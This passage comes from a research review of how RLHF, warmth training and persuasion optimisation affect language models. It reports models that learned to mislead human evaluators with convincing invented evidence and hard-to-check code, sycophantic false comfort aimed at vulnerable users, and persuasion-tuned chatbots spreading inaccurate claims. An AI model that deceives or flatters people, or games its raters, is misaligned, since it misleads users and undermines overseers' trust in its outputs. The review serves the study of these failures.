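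| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With only two answers to choose from, a mistake rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators did make an effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

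The evaluators' comments help to explain why they did worse. The untrained reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it argued for answer A and then finished with answer B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading it. In one case, a wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set.

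Wen and colleagues also trained the models with a reward given only when the chosen answer was right or the program passed every test. With this reward, correctness improved, people approved only slightly more outputs or even fewer, and the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose much less than under the original reward. On the reading task, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing, since training had not rewarded persuasive ones, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure. The comparison, which used a smaller sample of 160 questions, suggests that the original reward caused the misleading arguments and that reinforcement learning alone would not have produced them.

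### Problems with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the set-up Wen and colleagues had presented as standard RLHF was not standard. During training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the story.

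The chatbot therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, so training could only make the chatbot's writing more plausible. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it.

They repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both models the full story. The stories were too long for Llama 2, so they switched to Llama 3.1, and they also had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the story. Accuracy then stayed close to guessing, which shows that the large gain depended on access to the full story. But the original pattern of rising reward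 and falling accuracy did not return, so the change of model or prompt must account for part of the difference.

Wen and colleagues defended the design by arguing that a reward model without the passage imitates a busy person who can't check a long document, and that limits on text length are realistic. This is a fair description of some rating work, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot should lack the story too. The original paper mentioned neither restriction.

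The reading result no longer holds as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It shows only that when neither the chatbot nor the reward model can tell what is true, training produces arguments that also fool people, even people given three minutes with the source. Many requests for reassurance are similar. For example, the chatbot can't examine a user's mole, and the rater never learns how things turned out.

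The programming result is more reliable, though still not sound. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues thought these limits unlikely to explain most of the effect, but they didn't rerun that experiment or repeat any of the human evaluations. They don't dispute that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people, but they argue that this experiment provides little evidence of how strong the incentive is in practice.

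### Ratings from the users themselves

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters from users, and consider it clear that optimising for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people. In its account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI also partly blames short-term feedback. Paid raters can follow instructions, take their time and look things up. Users click thumbs-up on answers about their own lives, usually before finding out whether the answers were any good.

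User ratings are also plentiful. Jones and Bergen point out that companies already test advertising slogans on live audiences and could similarly tune a chatbot, using clicks, users' mood or signs of agreement in a conversation as feedback. Reinforcement learning might then produce persuasive techniques that no person had thought of.

Because the formula for the optimum applies to each prompt separately, the chatbot can also learn to treat people differently if their messages show what they want to hear. Suppose one user in ten writes messages that reveal a wish for comfort, and these users choose the cheerful reply over the accurate one 80% of the time. Everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Overall, the accurate reply wins 56% of the comparisons, so a developer looking at the total would see nothing wrong.

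If the model starts from an even split and β = 0.1, the odds of a cheerful reply to users who want comfort multiply by 4¹⁰, about a million. For everyone else, the odds shrink to about 1 in 58, or 1.7%. The chatbot would therefore seem almost always accurate in a test on ordinary users, while the worried minority would practically always get false comfort. These numbers are invented, and a real chatbot would sort people less cleanly, but the calculation shows why an average over all users can miss sycophancy that affects only a few of them. To find it, a tester would have to write the way those users write.

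### Training for warmth

Raters may like a warm reply for its warmth alone, and developers also deliberately train models to be warm. This would be harmless if changing a model's tone left its content unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether it does, using five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

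The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 pairs of messages, and rewrote every chatbot reply to be warmer while keeping its content. Then they trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies. They used no reward model or ratings, so the study isolates the effect of warmth, one of the things raters may like, but doesn't test the effect of training on raters' choices.

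The researchers compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked its marking. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across the tasks. The warm models' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge, and the average increase was 7.4 points. The Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026) gives the example of a claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, which most models dismiss, while a warmer one may begin by calling coughing an interesting response.

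The gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals widened when users expressed emotion. Ibrahim and colleagues added to each question a sentence in which the user mentioned an emotion, their relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. When the user was sad, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points for the same questions without that sentence. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot. When users volunteered a wrong answer, the gap was 11 points, or 12.1 if they also expressed an emotion.

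Several controls suggest that training in general did not cause the extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm replies were shorter, but after controlling for length, the error rate was still 7.0 points higher. The strongest evidence comes from two of the models, which the researchers also trained on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above. Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, also raised errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

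The rewriting is still a possible weakness. It is hard to make a correction warmer without softening it a little, and if the rewritten replies corrected people less firmly, the models would have learned to do the same along with the warmer tone. The result would still matter to developers, who would have the same difficulty writing their own examples, but in that case careful rewriting might avoid much of the damage.

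The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The abstracts of both versions give the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points. That is well above the average of 7.4 points on plain questions, and presumably reflects the models and conditions that fared worst. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in their announcement of the paper that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which readers could take for a typical figure. A fairer summary, based on the preprint's averages, would be about 7 extra errors per 100 plain questions, and about 12 when the user is sad.

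How much warmth a developer asks for also seems to matter. *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents* (Lalwani and Salam, 2026) varied only the system prompt. The researchers gave six models 80 invented messages in which people described unhealthy behaviour and asked for support with it, such as help staying awake to study for a third night in a row. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 2 on several qualities, and the researchers checked a tenth of the scores by hand.

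A prompt to be "supportive, empathetic, and friendly" raised the empathy score from 1.69 to 1.85 and left safety about the same. A prompt to "strongly validate the user's feelings" raised empathy no further, to 1.84, but it lowered the score for avoiding harmful encouragement from 1.44 without a prompt to 1.06, and the score for suggesting outside help from 1.26 to 0.75. In some replies, the model gave a brief warning and then spent the rest of the reply helping with the harmful plan.

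### Training the habit out

Better ratings would help, but training amplifies even a small remaining preference. If careful instructions cut the raters' preference for confident replies from 60% to 55%, the chatbot in the first example would still give confident replies 88% of the time. At 52%, it would give them 69% of the time. Developers could also strengthen the penalty for drift, but they would lose some of the improvement from training.

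Another option is to correct the reward directly. Shapira and colleagues ask what is the smallest change to a trained chatbot that keeps it from agreeing with false claims more often than the starting model did. Their answer is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false claim:

λ = β ln(m₁ / m₀)

or nothing if this is negative. In the confidence example, the same formula gives λ = 0.1 × ln 58, or 0.405, which exactly cancels the lead that the raters' taste created. The share of confident replies would stay at 50%. A penalty that differs for every prompt would be expensive to compute, so they also derive a version with a single λ for all false claims.

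They prove that this penalty is the smallest that works under their assumptions, but they haven't trained a chatbot with it. For practical evidence, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophantic replies from best-of-k selection. It is still unclear how much of RLHF's general benefit such a penalty would remove.

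The penalty should also apply only when the user is wrong, because a chatbot that lost reward for all agreement would learn to contradict people who are right. Developers therefore need to know which claims are false, and they need a way to detect agreement, which is often implicit. A reply can support a claim through what it leaves out, and training against an imperfect detector could favour the kinds of agreement it misses. Finally, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a starting model that was already sycophantic, perhaps because its example dialogues were, stays that way.

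Training on verified answers avoids most of this where verification is possible, and Wen and colleagues' comparison suggests that models trained this way mislead people less. But most advice cannot be checked automatically, and comfort is even harder to check.

Detection after training looks less promising. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had almost perfectly picked out the bad programs written by a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with the two easiest tests. That model may have had no internal sign of deceit to detect, since its training had rewarded whatever passed the tests.

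Changing the example dialogues used in warmth training may help. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, observe that ordinary warmth training also makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful output. Ibrahim and colleagues had found no such weakening in a simpler test of harmful requests. Cheung and Yang rewrote the user's side of the conversations to be disagreeable and paired it with warm, calming replies, so that the examples showed warmth without easy agreement. This made jailbreaks less successful in tests on four models. Their tests covered harmful requests, however, and a model that refuses those may still tell a sad user that a mistaken belief is right.

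A chatbot can follow an instruction to be very warm without approving of everything the user wants to do. In Lalwani and Salam's test, the strongly validating prompt made Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next much less safe, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 stayed about as safe as before. Those two models declined to endorse the harmful plans and named the risks, and Claude's scores for care stayed near the maximum. The two models' developers may already have separated warmth from validation, though the experiment can't show which part of the training made the difference.

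## Training and prompting models to change minds

A developer can also reward a chatbot for changing people's minds, whether or not they like its replies. This requires records of how conversations changed people's opinions, which take longer to collect than raters' choices between replies. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected such records for tens of thousands of conversations in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025).

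The researchers collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the UK, in three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. People rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for one of 707 positions, balanced between left and right. People needed only two turns to be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

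The models ranged from small open ones, which anyone can download and retrain, to GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

### Conversation compared with a written message

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions 2.9 and 3.6 points more than the messages did. The conversations also took longer and contained more text, so the difference doesn't come from the back-and-forth alone.

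In the first experiment, the researchers asked people for their opinions again a month later. Among those who answered both times, one set of conversations with GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 8.8 points at first and 3.2 points after a month, so 36% of the effect remained. In another set, which covered a much wider range of issues, 42% remained.

The written message's effect lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0 after a month, which left it almost level with the conversation's. Only one of the experiments made this comparison, and the one-month estimate for the message is imprecise (95% interval 1.5 to 4.5 points). Still, the advantage of conversation is well established only for opinions measured immediately afterwards.

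### Larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by its compute, the total number of calculations in its initial training. Across all the models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase:

persuasive effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(compute)

Commercial models differ in post-training as well as size. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave the open models identical training in ordinary conversation, and persuasion rose by 1.83 points per tenfold increase in size. Among the commercial models, the estimated rise was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so they found no reliable trend.

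The straight line may overestimate how persuasive very large models are. The smallest open model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinions by 1.2 points, and Qwen1.5-7B, with 23 times the compute, moved them by 5.4. Llama-3.1-405B, with over 200 times the compute of Qwen1.5-7B, moved them only 3.3 points more. However, a curve did not predict the results reliably better than a line.

Two versions of GPT-4o show how much a developer's post-training can matter. In the third experiment, the March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, slightly more than the 3.19 points the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, although outside estimates put their compute at about 5 and 12 times that of GPT-4o. The researchers assumed that both versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, but OpenAI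 does not disclose the details. The result can't show which part of the training made the model more persuasive, or whether OpenAI intended that effect.

### A reward for changing opinions

For their own training, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations for which they knew people's final opinions. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict its effect on the person's belief. In later experiments, they used this copy as a reward model for persuasion, choosing the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn (best-of-k selection).

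Selection raised the persuasive effect of two open models by an average of 2.32 points, from a starting level of 7.3. The small Llama-3.1-8B rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with a modest budget could therefore make a small model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, without depending on the company that runs it.

The same reward model had a smaller effect on commercial models. It made no difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63. The researchers suggest this is because commercial models write more consistent replies, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

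These figures probably understate what a persuasion reward could do. All the candidates at a given turn came from the same prompt, so the reward model could pick the best story but could not switch to statistics. The researchers also did not use the reward for reinforcement learning, which can build up changes in a model's behavior that selecting among its responses cannot.

They also trained the open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first experiment, in the same way that developers train chatbots on example dialogues. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a dialogue can change someone's opinion a lot because that person was easy to persuade, and the same replies may not work as well on other people. The reward model has an advantage here because it compares different replies to the same person at the same point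 in the conversation.

### Instructions and personal details

Prompting takes far fewer resources than training. In each conversation, the model received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the others added a strategy, mostly from research on how people persuade each other.

| Strategy in the prompt | Difference from the basic prompt, in points |
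|---|---|
| Give many facts and pieces of evidence | +2.29 |
| Choose freely among all the strategies | +1.37 |
| Argue as in a parliamentary debate | +1.26 |
| Show that other people agree | +0.04 |
| Tell stories and personal experiences | −0.02 |
| Appeal to the listener's own moral values | −0.78 |
| Draw out the listener's views at length before arguing | −1.53 |

In absolute terms, the information prompt (the first in the table) had a persuasive effect of 10.60 points, and the basic prompt had one of 8.34. The results do not show that stories or careful listening are weak methods when humans use them. People may find a chatbot's personal experiences unconvincing, and a model that spends several turns asking questions has fewer left for its argument.

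Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people worry chatbots will do, made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. They tested three methods. The simplest added the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it to the prompt. The other two trained the chatbot or the reward model on data that also included details such as age, gender, education and party. Together, the methods added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no single method added more than one point.

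That is a precise estimate of a small effect, but it covers only details supplied in advance. Even without them, the model could respond to what the person wrote during the conversation, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of adapting to a listener in general. It also provides little evidence about a chatbot that has talked to someone for months.

### Counting the claims

Hackenburg and colleagues think one mechanism, information density, links many of these results. Information density is the number of checkable factual claims a model makes in a conversation. For example, "rents rose by 8% last year" counts, but "this policy is simply unfair" does not.

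The researchers used GPT-4o to count the claims in 668,823 chatbot messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 of the messages, and their average count had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's. This is good agreement, but the researchers had chosen these messages to cover the full range from no claims to ten, and such a wide spread tends to raise correlations. All 198 messages also came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check didn't cover models that make far more claims per message.

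Prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion, and for 75% among commercial models. People's ratings of how much they had learned followed a similar pattern.

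None of this proves that the claims did the persuading. The researchers assigned prompts at random, so differences between prompts are real effects of the prompts. But a prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer, better organised or more confident. One can write the effect of a prompt as

effect = b × (number of claims) + u

where b is what a claim is worth and u is the effect of everything else the prompt changes. A line fitted across the prompts has the slope

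b + Cov(claims, u) / Var(claims)

which equals b only if u is unrelated to the number of claims. Suppose a prompt adds eight claims and 2.4 points of persuasion, or 0.30 points per claim. If it also makes the model sound like an expert, and this alone is worth 1.2 points, each claim is really worth only 0.15. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the claims and keep the rest of the reply the same.

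Some of the study's figures fit the explanation poorly. The persuasion reward model increased the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points it gained, so most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps choosing more relevant claims. In one part of the first experiment, the information prompt produced 8.9 claims per conversation and the debate prompt 5.7, but the debate prompt was at least as persuasive.

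### Whether facts carry the effect

The mechanism should hold for other models too. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) reused the information prompt word for word in a new experiment in August 2025, then ran another in November on newer models. The 19,145 participants discussed either the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. The outcome is the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, compared with a control group, so the figures can't be compared with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

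| Model and date of test | Effect with plain prompt, in points | Effect with information prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, August 2025 | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4, August 2025 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1, August 2025 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, November 2025 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
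| GPT-5, November 2025 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The information prompt did not increase persuasion on average across the models in either experiment. Chen and colleagues say it helped Claude and Grok and hurt GPT, but the gains are small compared with their margins of error. The evidence is strongest for the decline in GPT-4.1. That decline is also the most surprising of these differences, because the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had gained more than its predecessor from the same instruction. The effect of a persuasion prompt can evidently reverse between models from the same company.

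To find out which strategies had worked, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on ten strategies that another model had identified in samples of the text. As intended, the information prompt had led to more sources and numbers, but opinions did not change more in conversations that contained more of them. An extra point on the evidence score was associated with a change of only 0.007 on a five-point opinion scale, which is practically nothing. An extra point for urging the person to act, for example by calling a representative, was associated with a change of 0.379. GPT-5 with the plain prompt urged people to act unusually often.

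These associations are weaker evidence than the comparison of prompts, because nobody assigned the strategies at random. A chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once the person has been persuaded, in which case the persuasion caused the suggestion. It may also cite more statistics when someone resists, which would hide a real benefit of evidence. Chen and colleagues warn against interpreting the associations as causal.

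They also describe a more direct test by Lin and colleagues, who told models not to use facts or evidence when discussing an election and concluded that facts matter for persuasion. This test changes the claims on purpose, but a model that has to avoid every fact may argue worse in general, and that could be why people are less convinced.

The evidence therefore supports the explanation well for models from 2024 and early 2025, but less well for later ones. The two studies also differ in their range of topics, since one covered 707 positions and the other covered two policies. Facts may matter less for familiar disputes such as the minimum wage, where people have already heard the main arguments, than for obscure issues, but neither study tested this.

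### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. On the 198 messages that human fact-checkers also scored, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. Among open models with identical training, larger ones were more accurate.

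Changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect, in points | Share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Persuasion reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Imitation of persuasive dialogues, open models | +0.26 (not reliable) | +4.9 |

The information prompt also made the models less accurate. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third. GPT-4.5 with the information prompt scored 16 points higher in the third experiment than in the second, so the absolute levels are uncertain, and the drop within each experiment is more reliable.

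Falsehoods could themselves be persuasive, since a model that is free to invent figures can always produce one that supports its case. Alternatively, they could be a by-product of making so many claims. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose researchers worked on the study, favours neither explanation outright. But AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* gives a possible reason for the second, which is that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and turn to weaker material.

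To test whether false information makes a model more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. This did not increase persuasion compared with the ordinary information prompt. The estimated change was −0.73 points, which could be chance. Across the other conditions, models that made more false claims were no more persuasive than models that made the same total number of claims with fewer errors.

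Both results suggest that falsehood is a by-product of optimizing for persuasion, although the direct test was weak. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so people in the two groups heard a similar mix of true and false claims. A model that invented most of its evidence might be more persuasive or less. The experiment does show that a developer can get a less truthful model without asking for lies. The persuasion reward model, like a reward model trained on approval, did not score truthfulness.

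### Combining the methods

To estimate what a determined campaigner could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to predict the persuasive effect of every combination of chatbot, training, prompt and personal information. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects. They predicted each conversation's effect from data that excluded it, so that a result that was high by chance could not lead to its own selection.

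These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the shifts were 26.1 and 15.2 points. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is about seven false claims and sixteen true ones per conversation, compared with one and five on average.

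Citing evidence normally counts as rational persuasion, but hardly anyone can check 22 claims while a chatbot keeps adding more. The number of claims may also make the chatbot seem so expert that checking seems unnecessary. The models argued for whichever position the researchers assigned, left or right, so a large effect doesn't mean that people's opinions became better founded.

The 15.9-point figure comes from paid participants who had agreed to discuss an issue. They were not a representative sample of the UK, though weighting the main results by age, sex and education made little difference. A greater uncertainty, which both the researchers and AISI stress, is whether people outside a survey would choose to start a long political argument full of facts and sit through it.

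### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies have more reason to train models to increase sales or engagement than to change opinions about public policy. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes experiments in which language models learned to sell products, win votes and attract attention on social media, with language models also simulating the audience. In all three tasks, small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception, disinformation or harmful rhetoric.

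This agrees with the trade-off that Hackenburg and colleagues found, and the training went further by changing the models themselves instead of selecting among their replies. But simulated customers and people may be persuaded by different things, so the gains may not carry over to human audiences. The paper argues that this matters less for sales than it seems, because if people leave their shopping to AI agents, sellers' models will address other models in real markets too. Training against simulated buyers would then be realistic preparation.

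## Conversation experiments: measuring how far opinions move

Suppose 500 people talk to a chatbot that argues for a higher minimum wage, and afterwards they rate their support at 62 out of 100 on average. This doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded anyone. They may have favoured a higher wage already, or warmed to the idea just by thinking about it for ten minutes. Some sceptics may also have got annoyed and left before giving a rating, which would raise the average. The standard experiment includes steps to guard against each of these problems.

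### The steps of an experiment

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Some researchers average the answers to several similar questions, which gives a steadier measure than a single answer. The first rating lets researchers account for the opinions people already held. But it may hide part of the conversation's effect, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent.

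A computer then assigns each person at random to a persuasive conversation or a control group. If people could choose, those already open to persuasion might pick the conversation. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured.

People in an active control group do a similar task that contains no persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. Comparing against this group accounts for any effect of chatting or of answering the same questions twice. It also accounts for chance variation in ratings. Someone who happens to give an unusually low first rating will tend to give a higher one next time, and this drift looks like persuasion if the persuader always argues against the person's starting position.

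After the conversation, people answer the original questions again, and researchers compare the two groups. Drop-out can bias this comparison. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, and both groups would average 52 if everyone stayed. But the chatbot irritates the tenth of its group who most oppose the policy, and they leave. If their average was 20, the remaining people average (52 − 0.1 × 20) / 0.9 = 55.6, which looks like an effect of 3.6 points.

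In two of the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people talking to human persuaders dropped out at a higher rate than those in the AI and control groups. The researchers therefore made a pessimistic estimate of the AI's lead by removing the most favourable answers from the group that kept more people, until both groups had lost the same share. The AI was still ahead on this estimate.

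Answering to please the researcher is harder to rule out. People who have just heard ten minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer the researchers might want. The control group has no such clue, so subtracting its average doesn't remove the problem. Researchers can hide the purpose of the study or ask people to act on their opinion in a way that requires giving something up. They can also survey people again months later, when they remember less of the conversation and have less reason to go along with it. This second survey also shows whether the change lasted, but some people never reply, so researchers have to check drop-out again.

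### How many people it takes

In this invented example, 500 people talk to the chatbot and end up with an average of 62, while 500 people in the control group average 52. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 25, a measure of how widely they spread around the average. The effect is 10 points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance error in that figure, is

25 × √(1/500 + 1/500) = 1.58

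The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 1.58, or about 6.9 to 13.1. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect.

This is precise enough to show that the chatbot persuades people, but not to compare it with a slightly better one. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the true difference is d points. The number of people needed in each group is then

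n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / d²

To have 80% power, a study needs 98 people per group to detect a difference of 10 points and about 9,800 per group to detect a difference of 1 point. With 500 per group, it has that power only for differences of about 4.4 points or more, so it could easily miss a real difference of 2 points between a chatbot and a human.

Adjusting for the first rating makes it easier to detect a difference between groups. If the first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained spread from 25 to 25 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 15. Detecting a 1-point difference then takes about 3,500 people per group.

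Comparisons between AI and human persuaders also depend on how many people do the persuading. Twenty canvassers holding 50 conversations each give a less reliable estimate of how persuasive canvassers are in general than 1,000 canvassers holding one each, because a few unusually good or bad individuals can move the average. Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for this by including differences between individual persuaders in their statistical model.

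### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. Across 18,978 conversations, persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all with the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in *The levers of political persuasion*.

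The researchers tried hard to find people who could beat the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters could vote on which issues to argue. Both groups could win up to £1,000 and earned bonuses of roughly £8 or more per conversation, depending on how they did against the AI. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

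| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 paid hours of research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
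| AI | Prompt only | About 13 |

Selection and training evidently help people persuade, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of ordinary online workers. But the AI still outperformed the debaters by 4.6 points (interval 3.1 to 6.1). No individual clearly beat it either. The best person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same analysis. Each person's estimate was adjusted towards their group's average, because nobody held enough conversations for a reliable individual score. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

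The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

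Limiting the AI to human length and speed made a much bigger difference. Debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, whereas the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6, narrow enough to call a tie. Conversations lasted about as many turns as those with the unrestricted AI, so impatience alone doesn't explain the result.

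The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 without the limits, and persuaded people 4.2 points less. This is stronger evidence for the role of information density than a comparison of prompts, because the same models argued under both conditions. But the limits reduced everything the AI wrote, not only its facts. They also changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. At the 0.30 points per claim estimated in the levers study, 25 fewer claims should have reduced persuasion by 7.5 points. The smaller drop could mean that each additional claim adds less than the one before.

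The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Across conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People hardly noticed when claims were false, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. A satisfaction survey would therefore have produced similar results for misinformed and well-informed people.

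The fourth experiment tested behaviour. People talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser about the charity Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate. The canvassers' firm had raised money for this charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, a little over three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established (interval 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of a small bonus is also easier than setting up the monthly payment a charity might hope for.

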